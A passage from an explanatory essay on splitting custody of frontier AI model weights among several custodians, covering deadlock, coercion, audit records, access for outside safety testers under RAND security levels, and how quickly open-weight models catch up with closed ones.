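Stopping a model should be easier than starting it. Once the custodians have released their shares to an enclave, those who change their minds can't stop the model until the session ends. The custodians could limit each session to a day, so that any three of them could stop the model by refusing to renew the session. They could also give every custodian a stop button, but then any one of them could interrupt legitimate work.

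Custodians can cause a deadlock if enough of them refuse to provide their shares, even if no share is stolen or accidentally lost. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two governments could keep the model switched off to put pressure on the others in an unrelated dispute, and two companies could do so to hold back a competitor. This is tolerable if the aim is only to contain a dangerous model, but not if hospitals or power companies have come to rely on the model.

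Deadlock can also keep a group from replacing its custodians, because passing the secret to new ones takes the cooperation of enough old ones to reach the threshold. If three of five go bankrupt or stop answering before anyone replaces them, the other two can't restore the model or appoint successors. IANA reduces this danger by keeping a list of backup volunteers. Even a stable group needs replacements. IANA's register lists one officer from Benin who served from 2010 until he retired in 2022.

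### Coercion and accountability

A court order, a bribe or a threat to someone's family can extract a share, just as a break-in can. At SL5, RAND recommends guards and counterintelligence support for people with access to sensitive material, partly to reduce the risk that criminals or foreign agents will extort them. Using five custodians means more people need this protection, often in places with different police and laws.

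Custodians can make coercion less useful by storing their shares where they can't retrieve them alone. An attacker who threatens one of the root zone's volunteers gets only a key to a deposit box, and the volunteer would still have to use it in front of witnesses and cameras. A government that controls the building where the shares are stored is harder to resist, which is another reason to spread the sites over several countries.

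Secret sharing by itself leaves no record of who used the key. If three custodians meet privately and restore a model, the other two may never find out, and a copy that turns up later doesn't show which three were responsible. The root zone's managers deal with this by filming every ceremony, publishing the scripts and logs, and using outside auditors. BTW Media's article argues that this exposure matters more than the ceremony because it turns "hidden administrative privilege into a sequence that can be challenged". An automated process would work as well if it divided control, kept evidence and could be stopped.

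Even a good record leaves open who is to blame. If three custodians approve a request and the model's answer helps someone cause harm, each can point out that its share was useless without the other two. The custodians would have to agree in advance on who may approve what and who is liable.

### Access for safety testers

Outside testers need access that security rules tend to deny them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a current stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, leaving evaluators without the information they need. The paper distinguishes black-box access, where a tester sees only the model's answers, from grey-box access to some internal numbers and white-box access to everything, including the weights and training data.

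Split custody hardly affects black-box tests, which can run during any approved session. White-box tests are much harder to arrange. RAND bans third-party access to the weights at SL4, and even its SL3 rules exclude much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, because that software can read all the weights.

One way round this is to run the tester's code on a machine that holds the weights. RAND's SL3 allows an approved person to run any code on such a machine if its total output stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 20 gigabytes, which is plenty for test results. RAND adds that the limit needs a wide safety margin, since a thief could compress the weights or take only the most useful ones. This arrangement gives the tester more access than a chat window, but the custodians would have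 to review the code and approve the session, which adds delay.

A testing institute could also be a custodian and withhold its share until it had finished its tests. Under a 3-of-5 rule, though, the developer could use the shares of three other custodians. The institute could stop the developer only if its share were required, but then losing that share would make the model unrecoverable, as happened to the IACR's election results.

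### Other developers can train an equal model

Custodians can protect only the copy they hold. Other companies are training similar models, and some publish the weights. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best downloadable models with the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. From January to May 2026, the downloadable models were four months behind on average, about as large a gap as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 analysis had put the lag at three months.

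The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, when the best downloadable model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen.

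Better training methods also make it cheaper to catch up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that cost $78 million would cost under $10 million two years later, even if the price of computing stayed the same. Custodians can't lock these methods away as they can a file, because the methods exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. A rival who stole them could save years of work without obtaining any shares.

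The measured lags compare published models with closed models that customers can use, so they leave out any time a developer keeps a model internal. Custodians who receive their shares as soon as training ends could therefore keep a capability out of circulation for longer than four to seven months. If they first spend half a year negotiating who holds which share, a comparable model may already be available to download.
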